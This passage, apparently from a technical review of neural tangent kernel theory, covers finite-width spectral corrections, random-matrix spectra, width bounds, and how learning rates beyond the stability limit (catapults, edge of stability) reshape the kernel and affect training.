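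Deep networks in the ordered phase hardly train, as the previous section showed, even though that phase looks ideal by this measure. The practical choice for a deep network is therefore a critical initialisation with a small L/m. Orthogonal weights also help, since Combette and colleagues report that these weights control the leading random fluctuations of the NTK.

Variation in the entries affects the predictions more when it changes the relative sizes of the eigenvalues than when it scales them all equally. If a seed makes every entry 15% larger, all eigenvalues grow by 15%, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

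For inputs on the circle, the departure from the infinite-width limit can be calculated exactly for a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units and no biases. The empirical kernel's strength along a fixed wave is an average over the m independent units, and its mean equals the infinite-width eigenvalue at every width. Its standard deviation, relative to the mean, is 1.16/√m at frequency 2, 1.57/√m at frequency 4, and below 1.87/√m at all higher even frequencies. With 100 units, the time to learn frequency 4 therefore varies by about 16% between seeds, which is harmless for most purposes.

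Finite width also raises the largest eigenvalue and lowers the smallest, on average, when the average kernel equals the infinite-width one, as it does here. This is because the largest eigenvalue of an average of matrices is never above the average of their largest eigenvalues, and the smallest is never below the average of their smallest. In deeper networks, the average kernel can itself differ from the limit. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) finds that these corrections start at order 1/m.

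### Rank and the number of modes a width can support

A network with one hidden layer of width m, d-dimensional inputs and no biases has m(d + 1) parameters. For 10,000 examples with 100-dimensional inputs, a width of 100 therefore gives enough parameters for every eigenvalue to be positive. Deeper networks need even less width, because they have about m² weights between each pair of adjacent hidden layers. The limit on the kernel's rank matters most when only the output weights train, because the rank is then at most m.

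The weaker modes become inaccurate well before the rank runs out. For random-feature kernels, Bietti and Bach cite results that a network is wide enough to match the infinite-width error rate once m exceeds, roughly, the effective number of modes

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + c),

where c is the eigenvalue below which the ridge suppresses a mode. This is the sum of learned fractions from the test-error formula. The result assumes inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and other data may need more units.

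For λᵢ = i⁻², the sum is about 49 at c = 0.001 and about 496 at c = 0.00001. For λᵢ = i⁻ᵃ, it grows like c^(−1/a) as c shrinks. When a kernel's eigenvalues decay slowly, more modes lie above a given eigenvalue, so learning all of them takes a wider network.

Extra layers don't reduce the number of units required. Bietti and Bach (2020) used random ReLU features to learn a smooth function on a sphere, and one layer did better than two. They used about √n features for n examples (100 for 10,000), which is enough for the best possible error rate in some settings. Since depth leaves the decay exponent unchanged, the extra random layer probably added error without adding useful functions.

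The target may also have favoured the shallow network. It took the same value at opposite points of the sphere, and a single layer of ReLU features without biases produces almost only functions with this symmetry. Two layers use part of their capacity for odd functions, which this target doesn't contain. The experiment is good evidence that depth cannot replace width when the hidden weights stay random, but it doesn't measure how large the deeper network's disadvantage would be on other targets.

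### Spectra when width and data grow together

The infinite-width limit keeps the dataset fixed while the width grows. In practice the two are often of similar size, and random-matrix theory describes what happens then. Suppose that all n eigenvalues of the infinite-width feature kernel equal 1. A layer of finite width m spreads them between

(1 − √(n/m))² and (1 + √(n/m))².

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes this spread. The range is 0.81 to 1.21 for m = 100n, 0.09 to 2.91 for m = 2n, and 0 to 4 for m = n. When the width equals the number of examples, the feature kernel is therefore far from its infinite-width limit, even when that width is a thousand units.

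Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, extended this to deep networks whose widths are proportional to n and whose inputs are nearly perpendicular. Each layer shifts and rescales the spectrum of the layer before, then spreads it in the same way. With H hidden layers, the NTK has the same limiting spectrum as

rI + K_H + Σ s^(2(H−ℓ)) K_ℓ,

where the sum runs from ℓ = 0 to H − 1. Here K_ℓ is the matrix of inner products between the outputs of layer ℓ (the inputs themselves for ℓ = 0), I is the identity matrix and s is the average slope of the activation. The constant r is the sum of χᵏ − s²ᵏ for k from 1 to H, where χ is the average squared slope.

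The first term adds r to every eigenvalue, so the bulk of the spectrum stays away from zero even when the feature kernel's eigenvalues reach it. For an erf activation rescaled to give outputs of mean square 1, χ = 1.23 and s² = 0.91, and r is then 14% of the average eigenvalue with one hidden layer and 54% with five. Training the inner weights thus keeps the small eigenvalues away from zero at widths where training only the output weights would leave some of them near it.

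This protection has a drawback. Fan and Wang's scaling makes χ at least 1 for every activation, and above 1 for every nonlinear one, so these networks are in the chaotic phase. The growing identity term flattens the spectrum, which makes deep chaotic networks generalise badly.

In 2020 Fan and Wang tested the theory on 3,000 Gaussian inputs and networks with five hidden layers of width 6,000. The predicted spectra closely matched the measured ones. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a width of 10,000, the NTK prediction matched only after they removed the images' ten strongest principal components, though the feature kernel prediction matched even with those components left in. Ordinary images share strong common directions, so they are not nearly perpendicular to each other.

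Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue Distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Quadratic Scaling*, studied much narrower networks, with one hidden layer and about as many parameters as examples. The input dimension d and the width m both grow like √n, where n is the number of examples, so n/(dm) stays constant. The output weights contribute a matrix of rank about √n, so the hidden weights determine nearly the whole spectrum. The spectrum is the result of applying the Marchenko–Pastur spreading, with ratio n/(dm), to a fixed distribution that depends on the activation and the output weights.

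If that fixed distribution were a single value, the smallest positive eigenvalues would be

(1 − √(n/dm))²

times that value. With four times as many hidden weights as examples, the factor is 0.25. When n is 90% of dm, it is 0.0026, and the slowest modes take about 95 times as long to learn. If n exceeds dm, a share of at least 1 − dm/n of the eigenvalues is zero. A parameter count close to the number of examples is therefore a bad choice for training speed. Test error often peaks there too.

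The theorem assumes inputs with independent random entries. It also requires a slope without jumps, so it covers squared ReLU but not ReLU itself.

Both theorems describe how the eigenvalues are distributed as a whole. A vanishing share of them can lie outside the predicted range, so neither theorem bounds the smallest eigenvalue, λₙ. With 10,000 examples, a handful of eigenvalues near zero would barely change the distribution but would determine a convergence bound based on λₙ.

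### The smallest eigenvalue and the widths that proofs demand

Bounds on the smallest eigenvalue usually concern Θ without the division by n, so let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width Θ. The basic argument, given in *Understanding NTK Variance in Implicit Neural Representations* (2025), is that if the empirical kernel differs from the limit by at most μ/2 in spectral norm, then its smallest eigenvalue is at least μ/2 by Weyl's inequality for symmetric matrices.

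A crude estimate shows how much width this takes. If every entry has an error of about ε/√m, the whole error matrix has norm at most nε/√m. The condition then holds when

m ≥ 4ε²n²/μ².

For 10,000 examples with ε = μ = 1, this is 400 million units. The estimate is pessimistic because it assumes all the errors line up in one direction.

Sharper arguments show that far smaller widths are enough. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) describes a 2021 theorem that a deep ReLU network's NTK is well conditioned at initialisation if a single layer has width about n, up to logarithmic factors, and the input dimension grows at least as fast as log n. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) bound the smallest eigenvalue at initialisation for networks with smooth, bounded activations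 and width about n/μ₁, again up to logarithmic factors. μ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of the first hidden layer's infinite-width feature kernel. For random points on a sphere, it stays above a constant as long as n grows no faster than a power of the input dimension.

Proofs about training need more width, because the eigenvalue has to stay positive throughout training. Tsipory and colleagues analyse gradient descent with added random noise and a penalty on large weights. Their convergence theorem requires a width of roughly (n/μ₁)², or about 100 million units per layer for n = 10,000 examples and μ₁ = 1. According to Seleznova and Kutyniok, one earlier guarantee that a ReLU kernel is close to its limit needs a width that grows with depth L like L⁶ log L, so doubling the depth multiplies the required width by more than 64.

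These widths are sufficient for the proofs, but networks thousands of times narrower train without difficulty. The comparison of bounds with measured losses also showed that the smallest eigenvalue is a poor guide to training time. A convergence guarantee doesn't imply that the kernel stays fixed. The argument of Tsipory and colleagues doesn't require the weights to stay near their starting values, and in their experiments the parameter gradients moved away from their initial values.

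### How far the kernel moves

At fixed depth, earlier proofs and experiments that Seleznova and Kutyniok cite put the kernel's change during training at order 1/m. Hanin and Nica calculated how this depends on depth for a critical ReLU network that takes one step on a single example. The average relative change in Θ(x, x), divided by the learning rate, is

(L²/md) e^(5L/m)

up to constant factors, where d is the input dimension. With ten layers, increasing the width from 100 to 1,000 reduces this expression by a factor of about 16. Doubling the depth of a wide network increases it about fourfold, so a deeper network needs much more width to stay lazy.

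In 2022, Seleznova and Kutyniok extended the one-step calculation to the other two phases, keeping the learning rate constant as depth and width grew together. The relative change tends to zero in the ordered phase and to infinity in the chaotic phase. This divergence is partly due to the constant learning rate, since a deep chaotic network is stable only at exponentially small rates.

One step is also a weak test of what happens over a whole training run. The same paper trained 20-layer ReLU networks of width 300 on MNIST with the Adam optimiser. Kernel entries for pairs of digits from the same class grew relative to those for pairs from different classes, most rapidly early in training. The kernel changed noticeably even in the ordered phase.

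Fan and Wang saw the effect on the spectrum in 2020, when they trained a network with three hidden layers of width 800 to reproduce the output of a single unit on 1,000 examples. A few eigenvalues became very large and separated from the rest, and two eigenvectors of the trained feature kernel accounted for 96% of the variance of the labels. When the width is close to the number of examples, even an accurate initial spectrum can fail to describe what the trained network has learned.

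### When eigenvalues grow with width

Whether the eigenvalues approach a limit depends on the parameterisation. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, calculated the largest eigenvalue for wide random networks under both the standard parameterisation, the common software default, and the NTK parameterisation, whose factors of 1/√m divide the squared gradients by m. With n fixed, the eigenvalues of Θ/n scale as follows.

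| | Standard | NTK parameterisation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | grows like m | independent of m |
| Average eigenvalue | grows like m/n | falls like 1/n |
| Largest divided by average | grows like n | grows like n |

Going from width 256 to 1,024 in the standard parameterisation therefore multiplies the eigenvalues by about four. This is only a change of scale, and dividing the learning rate by four cancels it. It says nothing about which targets the wider network learns more easily. (Under μP the sizes follow yet another rule, and they can change during training.)

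Karakida and colleagues describe the standard spectrum as pathological because its average falls like 1/m while its largest eigenvalue grows like m. They average over all P eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, one per parameter. This matrix shares its nonzero eigenvalues with Θ/n. In a wide network nearly all of the P eigenvalues are zero, and adding parameters adds more zeros, so this average falls even though the average over the n training modes grows with width.

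The number of outputs also affects the top of the spectrum. In networks with biases, or with an activation whose average output isn't zero, Karakida and colleagues found one very large eigenvalue for each output. Subtracting each output's mean over the dataset removes these eigenvalues. In their 2019 experiments with ReLU networks, they kept the width equal to the number of examples and increased both. With the means subtracted, the eigenvalues of Θ stayed within a fixed range. Anyone comparing spectra at two widths should therefore subtract the means, or at least report the largest eigenvalues separately.

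### A test for sufficient width

One can test whether a given width is enough for a particular dataset and target by comparing spectra across seeds and across widths, using only the modes in which the target has weight. None of the formulas above gives that width.

1. Choose about a thousand inputs and compute the empirical NTK for ten seeds at the planned width. Divide each matrix by its trace, to remove changes of scale that the learning rate can absorb.
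2. Find the modes that contain most of the target, for instance 95% of its variance, and put modes with similar eigenvalues into groups. Record each group's average eigenvalue and its share of the target for every seed.
3. Repeat the calculation at twice the width, with the same inputs.
4. Insert both sets of eigenvalues and target coefficients into the formula for the training loss L(t), and compare the predicted curves.

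The grouping matters because changing the seed, like changing the sample, mixes eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues. For the square wave on the circle, with trained biases, the groups at frequencies 1 and 3 contain 90% of the target's variance. Disagreement at frequency 2 or 4 does not matter for this target.

If the width is in the range where the theory applies, doubling it should reduce the spread between seeds by a factor of about 1.4. Ten seeds are too few to confirm this reduction, because they determine a standard deviation only to within about 24%. The average over seeds is more useful. If its distance from the limit is proportional to 1/m, where m is the width, the difference between the averages at widths m and 2m equals the distance that remains at 2m. A 3% difference in a group's eigenvalue therefore means the wider network is about 3% from the limit, and its predicted training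 time for that group is off by about the same amount.

*Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) makes this kind of comparison on a real problem in particle physics, using networks that estimate parton distributions, which describe how a proton's momentum is divided among its constituents. The study computed the initial NTK for 100 seeds in each of several architectures. As the networks grew, the relative spread of the kernel's norm shrank, while most eigenvalues stayed the same within their error bars. At every size, the spectrum fell by several orders of magnitude after the first few eigenvalues. Small differences are hard to see on a logarithmic plot with that range, so the results are stronger evidence about the spectrum's overall shape than about its exact values.

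The comparison at initialisation doesn't detect changes in the kernel during training. To measure them, one can train at both widths for the same number of steps and compute ‖Θₜ − Θ₀‖/‖Θ₀‖, the relative change in the kernel after t steps. In the lazy regime, this change should be small and should roughly halve when the width doubles. If it doesn't shrink as the width increases, the spectrum at initialisation will not predict the rest of training, even if the seeds agree closely.

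If a network passes both checks, the fixed-kernel predictions are reliable at the planned width, and more width would change little as long as training stays lazy. Failing the second check is no reason to widen the network if the goal is low test error. In the 2021 CIFAR-10 comparison by Hayou and colleagues, ordinary training, which let the kernel change, was more accurate than the fixed kernel at every depth listed.

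## Choosing the learning rate: the stability limit and what lies beyond it

If a network's kernel stays fixed, training converges only when the learning rate η is below 2/λ₁, where λ₁ is the kernel's largest eigenvalue. Real networks often train well at higher rates, and their kernels then change substantially, even when the networks are very wide. The learning rate mainly affects training speed below this limit, but at higher rates it also affects what the network learns, and the spectrum at initialisation no longer predicts the result.

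### Where the limit comes from

Each step multiplies the error along mode i by 1 − ηλᵢ. The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so ηλᵢ has to be below 2. The largest eigenvalue sets the strictest condition, η < 2/λ₁. When η is between 1/λ₁ and 2/λ₁, the factor for the top mode is negative, so each step overshoots and the error along that mode changes sign but still shrinks.

The table gives the number of steps needed to shrink the error tenfold for each of the three modes from the first section, which have eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.001.

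| Learning rate | Eigenvalue 1 | Eigenvalue 0.1 | Eigenvalue 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22 | 2,301 |
| 1.9 | 22 | 11 | 1,211 |
| 2.1 | grows tenfold every 24 steps | 10 | 1,095 |

Raising the learning rate η from 1/λ₁ to just under 2/λ₁ slows the top mode and makes the slow modes at most twice as fast, so no stable rate can make up for a large condition number. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors do not depend on η, so two runs with the same ηt, where t is the number of steps, learn nearly the same function, apart from any leftover error in the top modes.

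The limit depends on how one defines the loss. Without the factor ½, the gradient doubles and the limit becomes 1/λ₁. Some of the papers below use that definition, and their limits appear here converted to the ½ convention.

### Predicting the limit from one kernel value

When the input dimension d is large, a single kernel value is enough to estimate the limit. In the approximation of Yang and Salman, the eigenvalue of the constant mode equals Θ(x, x′) for two perpendicular inputs, and all other eigenvalues are smaller by a factor of order d or more. The predicted limit is therefore 2 divided by that kernel value. For ReLU networks without biases, with the variance in each layer kept at 1, this gives:

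| Hidden layers | Kernel at right angles | Predicted limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.48 | 0.58 |

The formula fails for an erf network without biases, whose kernel is zero for orthogonal inputs. The kernel's largest eigenvalue belongs to degree 1 and is of order 1/d.

In 2019 Yang and Salman compared the prediction with the largest learning rate at which stochastic gradient descent did not diverge, which they found by bisection. They varied the depth, the activation and the variances of weights and biases. The inputs came from MNIST, CIFAR-10, a 128-dimensional Boolean cube, a sphere and a Gaussian distribution. When they trained only the output layer, the prediction was very accurate on all five. When they trained every layer, the prediction was still closely correlated with the true maximum but usually too low, and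 the gap tended to be larger for deeper networks. They concluded that half the predicted rate should always be safe.

The image results depend on preprocessing. Yang and Salman centred each image and scaled it to a fixed length, which probably makes typical pairs of images closer to perpendicular. With other preprocessing the predictions were less accurate, and for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 images transformed to remove correlations between pixels, they no longer even correlated with the results. Measuring λ₁ on the data is safer in such cases, and takes only a few hundred inputs and the Lanczos method.

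### How the limit changes with depth

Xiao and colleagues' formulas for the largest eigenvalue also show how the learning rate limit changes with depth. As before, L is the number of layers, q the variance in each layer, n the number of training inputs and χ the factor by which a layer multiplies small squared differences.

- In the ordered phase, the limit settles at 2(1 − χ)/q.
- At criticality, it falls as 6/(qL) for tanh and erf, and as 8/L for ReLU with q = 1.
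- In the chaotic phase, it eventually falls as 2n(χ − 1)/(qχᴸ).

For the three erf networks of the section on initialisation, with 1,000 training inputs, the limits are roughly as follows.

| Layers | Ordered | Critical | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The exponential fall in the chaotic phase starts late because the formula contains a factor of n. At 20 layers, the chaotic network still has a higher learning rate limit than the critical network. At 100 layers, its limit halves with every seven layers added. A rate tuned at one depth can therefore be far too high at another.

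In 2020 Xiao and colleagues tested the limit on ten-layer networks with a range of weight variances. Training failed once the learning rate exceeded about 4/λ₁. They say this matches their prediction, but their formula gives 2/λ₁. The factor of two may come from a different definition of the loss, or it could be real, since training a simple nonlinear model also breaks down at 4/λ₁.

### The catapult mechanism

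That model comes from *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020). It has one hidden layer of m linear units and a single training input, x = 1, with target 0. With input weights u and output weights v, the output is f = u·v/√m and the loss is f²/2. The kernel is a single number, λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m, which starts near 2.

A training step subtracts ηfv/√m from u and ηfu/√m from v. Multiplying out the new product and the new lengths gives, without any approximation,

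f ← (1 − ηλ + η²f²/m) f

λ ← λ + (ηf²/m)(ηλ − 4).

In a wide network, the terms with f²/m are negligible while f² is much smaller than m, and the first line reduces to the usual fixed-kernel update. If ηλ is between 2 and 4, f grows. λ decreases because ηλ is below 4, and the decrease becomes large once f² is comparable to m. λ then drops below 2/η, f starts to shrink, and training converges. If ηλ starts above 4, λ grows along with f and training diverges. The critical rate is therefore 2/λ and the maximum rate is 4/λ, using the initial λ for both.

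With m = 1,000 units, η = 1.5 and an initial output of 1, the equations give:

| Step | Loss | λ | ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 1.99 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 99 | 1.87 | 2.81 |
| 5 | 185 | 1.52 | 2.28 |
| 6 | 37 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 11 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The loss rises 370-fold in five steps and is below its starting value after eleven. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. The kernel shrinks to about a sixteenth of its initial size, so the network learns this mode more slowly, but training would remain stable at a much higher learning rate.

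Extra width delays a catapult but does not prevent it. The output has to grow by a factor of about √m, which takes ln √m / ln(ηλ − 1) steps. At ηλ = 3, that is about five steps for a thousand units and ten for a million. Proofs that wide networks stay lazy assume that, as width grows, either the learning rate stays below the limit or the number of steps stays fixed, so they do not rule out a catapult.

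With many training inputs, the error grows fastest along the top eigenvector and soon points almost entirely in that direction. The equations for λ₁ then have nearly the same form as above, with the same critical and maximum rates.

### Catapults in real networks

In 2020 Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for the effect in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with squared loss. At learning rates η below 2/λ₁, the top eigenvalue stayed constant early in training. Between 2/λ₁ and 4/λ₁, it fell below 2/η, while the loss rose for fewer than ten steps and then recovered. ReLU networks still trained at rates up to about 12/λ₁, whereas a tanh network failed closer to 4/λ₁. The linear model does not explain the wider range for ReLU, but this range would account for much of the underprediction Yang and Salman saw.

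The network can become lazy again after the catapult. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 512 MNIST digits and replaced it with its linearisation after ten steps. For learning rates up to about 4/λ₁, the linearised network reached the same accuracy as the original. In that range, one can therefore recompute the spectrum after the loss recovers and use the fixed-kernel formulas from then on.

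Whether catapults improve test accuracy depends on how one compares the runs. After a fixed number of steps, the best rate was always above 2/λ₁ and often close to the maximum, but this comparison favours high rates because runs at low rates have reached a smaller ηt. At equal ηt, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had about the same accuracy at all rates up to the maximum. A wide residual network still did best above 2/λ₁ if every run finished at the same low rate. The runs with small rates had higher training accuracy at equal ηt, so the residual network's higher test accuracy above 2/λ₁ did not come from fitting the training set better.

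### The edge of stability

A network can also start below the limit and reach it during training. In ordinary networks trained on the full dataset at a constant learning rate, the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, tends to rise to about 2/η and then oscillate around it. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) credit this observation, known as the edge of stability, to Cohen and colleagues (2021). With squared loss, the sharpness nearly equals λ₁, so the learning rate determines where the top of the NTK spectrum ends up.

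The effect occurs only if the kernel grows, so a truly lazy network at a stable rate never reaches the edge. In other networks, a rate that is safe at initialisation may become unsafe during training. If λ₁ starts at 1 and η is 0.5, the network reaches the edge when λ₁ grows to 4.

A two-layer linear network shows what happens there. Jiang and colleagues start from small weights, for which the hidden layer soon behaves like a single unit. Let v be the vector of that unit's values on the n training inputs and c its output weight. The network's outputs are cv, and the NTK on the training set is

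Θ = c²XᵀX + vvᵀ,

where the columns of X are the inputs. If g is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, the sharpness s is approximately gc². Training then goes through a cycle:

1. While s is below 2/η, the network fits the target, and both c² and ‖v‖² grow.
2. Once s exceeds 2/η, the error along the top eigenvector of XᵀX changes sign at every step and grows.
3. When this error is large enough, c² begins to fall, but ‖v‖² keeps growing.
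4. After s has dropped below 2/η, the error shrinks and the cycle can start again.

The opposite movements of c² and ‖v‖² in the third stage are what change the eigenvectors. If e is the large error along the top eigenvector, a step changes ‖v‖² by about

ηge²(ηs − 2),

which is positive whenever the sharpness is above 2/η. The part with η² comes from the finite size of the step. Analyses that treat training as a continuous flow omit it, but here it outweighs the first-order part because ηs is above 2.

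By this stage v points almost exactly along the target y, so the term vvᵀ in the kernel strengthens the target's direction relative to those of the data. The ratio α = ‖v‖²/c² determines which kernel eigenvector the target aligns with best. For example, if XᵀX has eigenvalues 10 and 3 above a flat tail at 1, the target aligns best with the second eigenvector when α is roughly between 2 and 9, and with the first above 9. Jiang and colleagues prove that α is higher after a period of falling sharpness than before it. The proof assumes that the data have a few dominant directions and an otherwise flat spectrum, and that the loss after a spike is no higher than before it.

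### Larger rates and alignment with the target

Jiang and colleagues also tested the effect experimentally. Within each experiment, they started all runs from the same weights and continued them to roughly the same training loss, so the higher alignment at larger learning rates did not come from fitting the data more closely.

Their linear network had 400 hidden units and learned a linear target from 200 Gaussian inputs in 400 dimensions. Larger learning rates gave higher kernel–target alignment, and more of the target moved into the leading eigenvectors. The eigenvalues, divided by the norm of the vector of all eigenvalues, barely changed, so nearly all of the gain came from the eigenvectors rotating. They rotated while the sharpness was falling.

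The nonlinear networks were a four-layer fully connected GeLU network, a small vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) and the convolutional network VGG-11. Each learned to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images, with about 2,000 images in total and labels of ±1. In all three, larger learning rates again gave higher alignment. The table shows the sum of the changes in alignment over the stretches of training that Jiang and colleagues examined at one learning rate.

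| Network | Steps with falling sharpness | Change in alignment | Steps with rising sharpness | Change in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer GeLU | 12 | +0.057 | 36 | −0.015 |
| Vision transformer | 55 | +0.021 | 240 | −0.010 |
| VGG-11 | 9 | +0.127 | 27 | +0.016 |

A lower λ₁ could raise the score by itself, because it reduces the kernel norm in the denominator. But Jiang and colleagues also measured how much of the target lay along each eigenvector, and larger learning rates shifted the target towards the leading eigenvectors in these networks too. The same happened in a 20-layer residual network and a small BERT language model that they fine-tuned on 1,024 film reviews.

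Experiments with the central flow give stronger evidence than the timing alone that falling sharpness causes the higher alignment. The central flow is a differential equation that follows the smoothed path of gradient descent at the edge of stability. It adds a penalty on sharpness to ordinary gradient flow, and the learning rate affects its path only through this penalty. In the GeLU network, the central flow reproduced the higher alignment at larger learning rates. When Jiang and colleagues removed the penalty partway through training, alignment ended up lower than when they kept it. They found the same in other architectures.

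The evidence that a higher learning rate improves predictions on new data is weaker. In one comparison at equal ηt, raising the rate from 0.8 to 1.2 reduced the test loss from 1.211 to 1.199, a difference of only 1%.

### Loss spikes with small batches

In stochastic gradient descent, the learning rate limit differs from batch to batch. For a batch of b examples, it depends on the largest eigenvalue of the batch's kernel matrix, divided by b. In a very deep critical ReLU network, the off-diagonal kernel entries are a quarter of the diagonal ones. The limit is then about 9% lower for a batch of 32 than for a large dataset, about 27% lower for a batch of 8, and 75% lower for a single example. In real data, some batches have larger eigenvalues than others, so a learning rate can be stable for most batches and too high for a few.

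Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Catapults in SGD*, found that this explains most spikes in the training loss. When they trained on one example at a time, with a learning rate too high for only one of the examples, the loss spiked only at steps that used that example. They then trained three networks on 128 CIFAR-10 images in larger batches. Of the steps that increased the loss, 95% to 97% used a batch whose stability limit was below the learning rate. The spikes occurred almost entirely along the top eigenvector of the NTK, and λ₁ dropped at each one. Error in the other directions kept falling with only small oscillations, which is why the loss recovered quickly.

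Zhu and colleagues triggered several catapults in full-batch training by raising the learning rate after each recovery. Each catapult lowered λ₁, which raised the stability limit, so the networks eventually trained at rates that would have made them diverge at the start. This is a reason to reach a high learning rate gradually.

Smaller batches gave more catapults and, in these experiments, better predictions. On one synthetic target, going from all 2,000 examples to batches of 50 reduced the test loss only from 0.74 to 0.71, but batches of 5 reduced it to 0.42. The network's input-gradient alignment rose from 0.81 with the largest batch to 0.95 with the smallest. This score measures whether the network's output responds to the same input directions as the true function, by comparing the average outer product of the output's gradients with respect to the input (AGOP) for the two functions.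 These runs used half the critical rate of the full dataset, so any catapults came from individual batches. At a fortieth of the critical rate, batch size made little difference to the test loss, which supports catapults as the cause, although gradient noise also becomes weaker at lower rates.

### Outliers and heavy tails after training

The learning rate and the optimiser can also change the shape of the whole spectrum. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) trained the same two-layer tanh network, with 1,000 input dimensions and 1,500 hidden units, in four ways on 2,000 examples. The target depended mainly on one direction in the input.

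| Training | Learning rate | Spectrum afterwards | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | unchanged | 0.364 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | unchanged | 0.369 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | unchanged bulk and one outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | heavy tail | 0.211 |
| Regression with the initial kernel | – | – | 0.319 |

The outlier is a single eigenvalue well above the rest, and it appeared only when the learning rate exceeded a threshold. Its eigenvector pointed towards the labels, and the leading direction of the hidden weights pointed towards the input direction that determined the target. With a heavy tail, many eigenvalues move out of the original range. The two networks whose spectra did not change were trained at a low rate, and they did worse than regression with the initial kernel.

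Wang and colleagues proved that the bulk stays unchanged under full-batch gradient descent on the hidden weights, for smooth activations and a large enough ratio of width to input dimension. The Frobenius norm of the kernel's change stays below a constant as the network and dataset grow, so only a limited number of eigenvalues can move noticeably. This preserves the overall distribution but still allows outliers.

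A heavy tail does not guarantee good predictions. Drawing the initial weights from a heavy-tailed distribution produces a heavy tail without any learning, and one trained network with heavy-tailed weights predicted worse than a constant would. The tail helped when its eigenvectors contained the directions the target depended on, as Wang and colleagues saw with Adam on a target with five such directions.

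They also trained a small convolutional network on two classes of CIFAR-10. Its test accuracy was 79% with full-batch gradient descent, 84% with stochastic gradient descent and 86.4% with Adam. Full-batch gradient descent left the spectrum unchanged, while Adam gave it the heaviest tail. No new outliers appeared, because the initial spectrum already had some. In such networks, an outlier after training is therefore evidence of feature learning only if its eigenvector has also turned towards the labels.

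### Lowering the rate during training

*Neural Spectrum Alignment* (Kopitkov and Indelman, 2019) defines the speed of a mode as 1 − |1 − ηλᵢ|, the fraction of its error that a step removes when the kernel is fixed. Near the stability limit, this speed is low for the largest eigenvalues as well as the smallest. If λ₁ = 1, halving the learning rate from 1.9 to 0.95 raises the speed of the top mode from 0.1 to 0.95 and halves the speed of the slow modes. Lowering the rate late in training therefore removes leftover error in the top modes.

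In practice, the kernel also adjusts to the learning rate. Kopitkov and Indelman trained a network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a greyscale picture of the Mona Lisa from 10,000 sampled points, lowering the learning rate η every 100,000 steps. The eigenvalues grew throughout training and jumped further after each reduction, and λ₁ stayed roughly proportional to 1/η. Researchers later described the edge of stability, which would produce the same pattern.

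The slow modes may lose less speed than the fixed-kernel formula predicts, because growing eigenvalues offset the lower rate. The top eigenvectors aligned with the target during training, but after each rate reduction the target spread over more of them. This is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' later finding that alignment grows slowly or declines while sharpness rises. It also suggests that reducing the rate early could lose some of the benefit of a high initial rate, though neither experiment tested the timing.

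### Disagreements about the mechanism

In these studies, large learning rates change the kernel in ways that often help, but the proposed explanations differ. Lewkowycz and colleagues attribute the benefit to flatter minima (solutions with a small λ₁). Their own convolutional network is a counterexample, because its accuracy was unrelated to λ₁ at equal ηt.

Zhu and colleagues argue instead that catapults teach the network which input directions matter. Jiang and colleagues tested this in their linear network with learning rates of 0.005 and 0.01. Kernel–target alignment jumped at the edge of stability, but input-gradient alignment did not increase significantly. Sharpness can therefore fall without significantly improving input-gradient alignment. However, they tested only one linear network, while Zhu and colleagues found their correlation in nonlinear networks on seven datasets. Zhu and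 colleagues also found that catapults helped less when the target depended on all input directions, so their explanation may hold only for targets that depend on a few directions.

Studies also appear to conflict over whether the eigenvalues or the eigenvectors change. In the linear network of Jiang and colleagues, the relative eigenvalues hardly moved, while Wang and colleagues saw a new outlier eigenvalue. Differences in the data probably explain this. The linear network's data had dominant directions from the beginning, so the target could move into an existing large mode, whereas Wang and colleagues used data without dominant directions, so a large mode for the target had to form first.

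That experiment also leaves open whether instability is necessary at all. A rough estimate from random-matrix theory puts the network's full-batch stability limit above 100 at initialisation, so a learning rate of 22 could exceed the limit only on individual batches or after the top eigenvalue had grown. For full-batch training at the edge of stability, the central-flow experiments give good evidence that falling sharpness raises alignment. For small batches, none of these studies separated the effect of catapults from that of gradient noise.

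### Picking a rate

The right range of learning rates depends on whether the fixed-kernel predictions need to hold. If they do, a sensible learning rate η is 1/λ₁, with λ₁ measured on batches of the size used in training. This is half the stability limit of 2/λ₁, which leaves room for variation between batches and for growth of the kernel. One should measure λ₁ again during training, because the initial spectrum is no longer a reliable guide if λ₁ has moved towards 2/η.

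If test accuracy matters more, the search should extend above 2/λ₁, up to about 4/λ₁ for tanh and 12/λ₁ for ReLU. At these rates, a brief spike in the loss during the first hundred steps is normal and no reason to stop the run. Comparing runs at equal ηt, all ending with the same low rate, shows whether a high rate gives a better solution or only trains faster.

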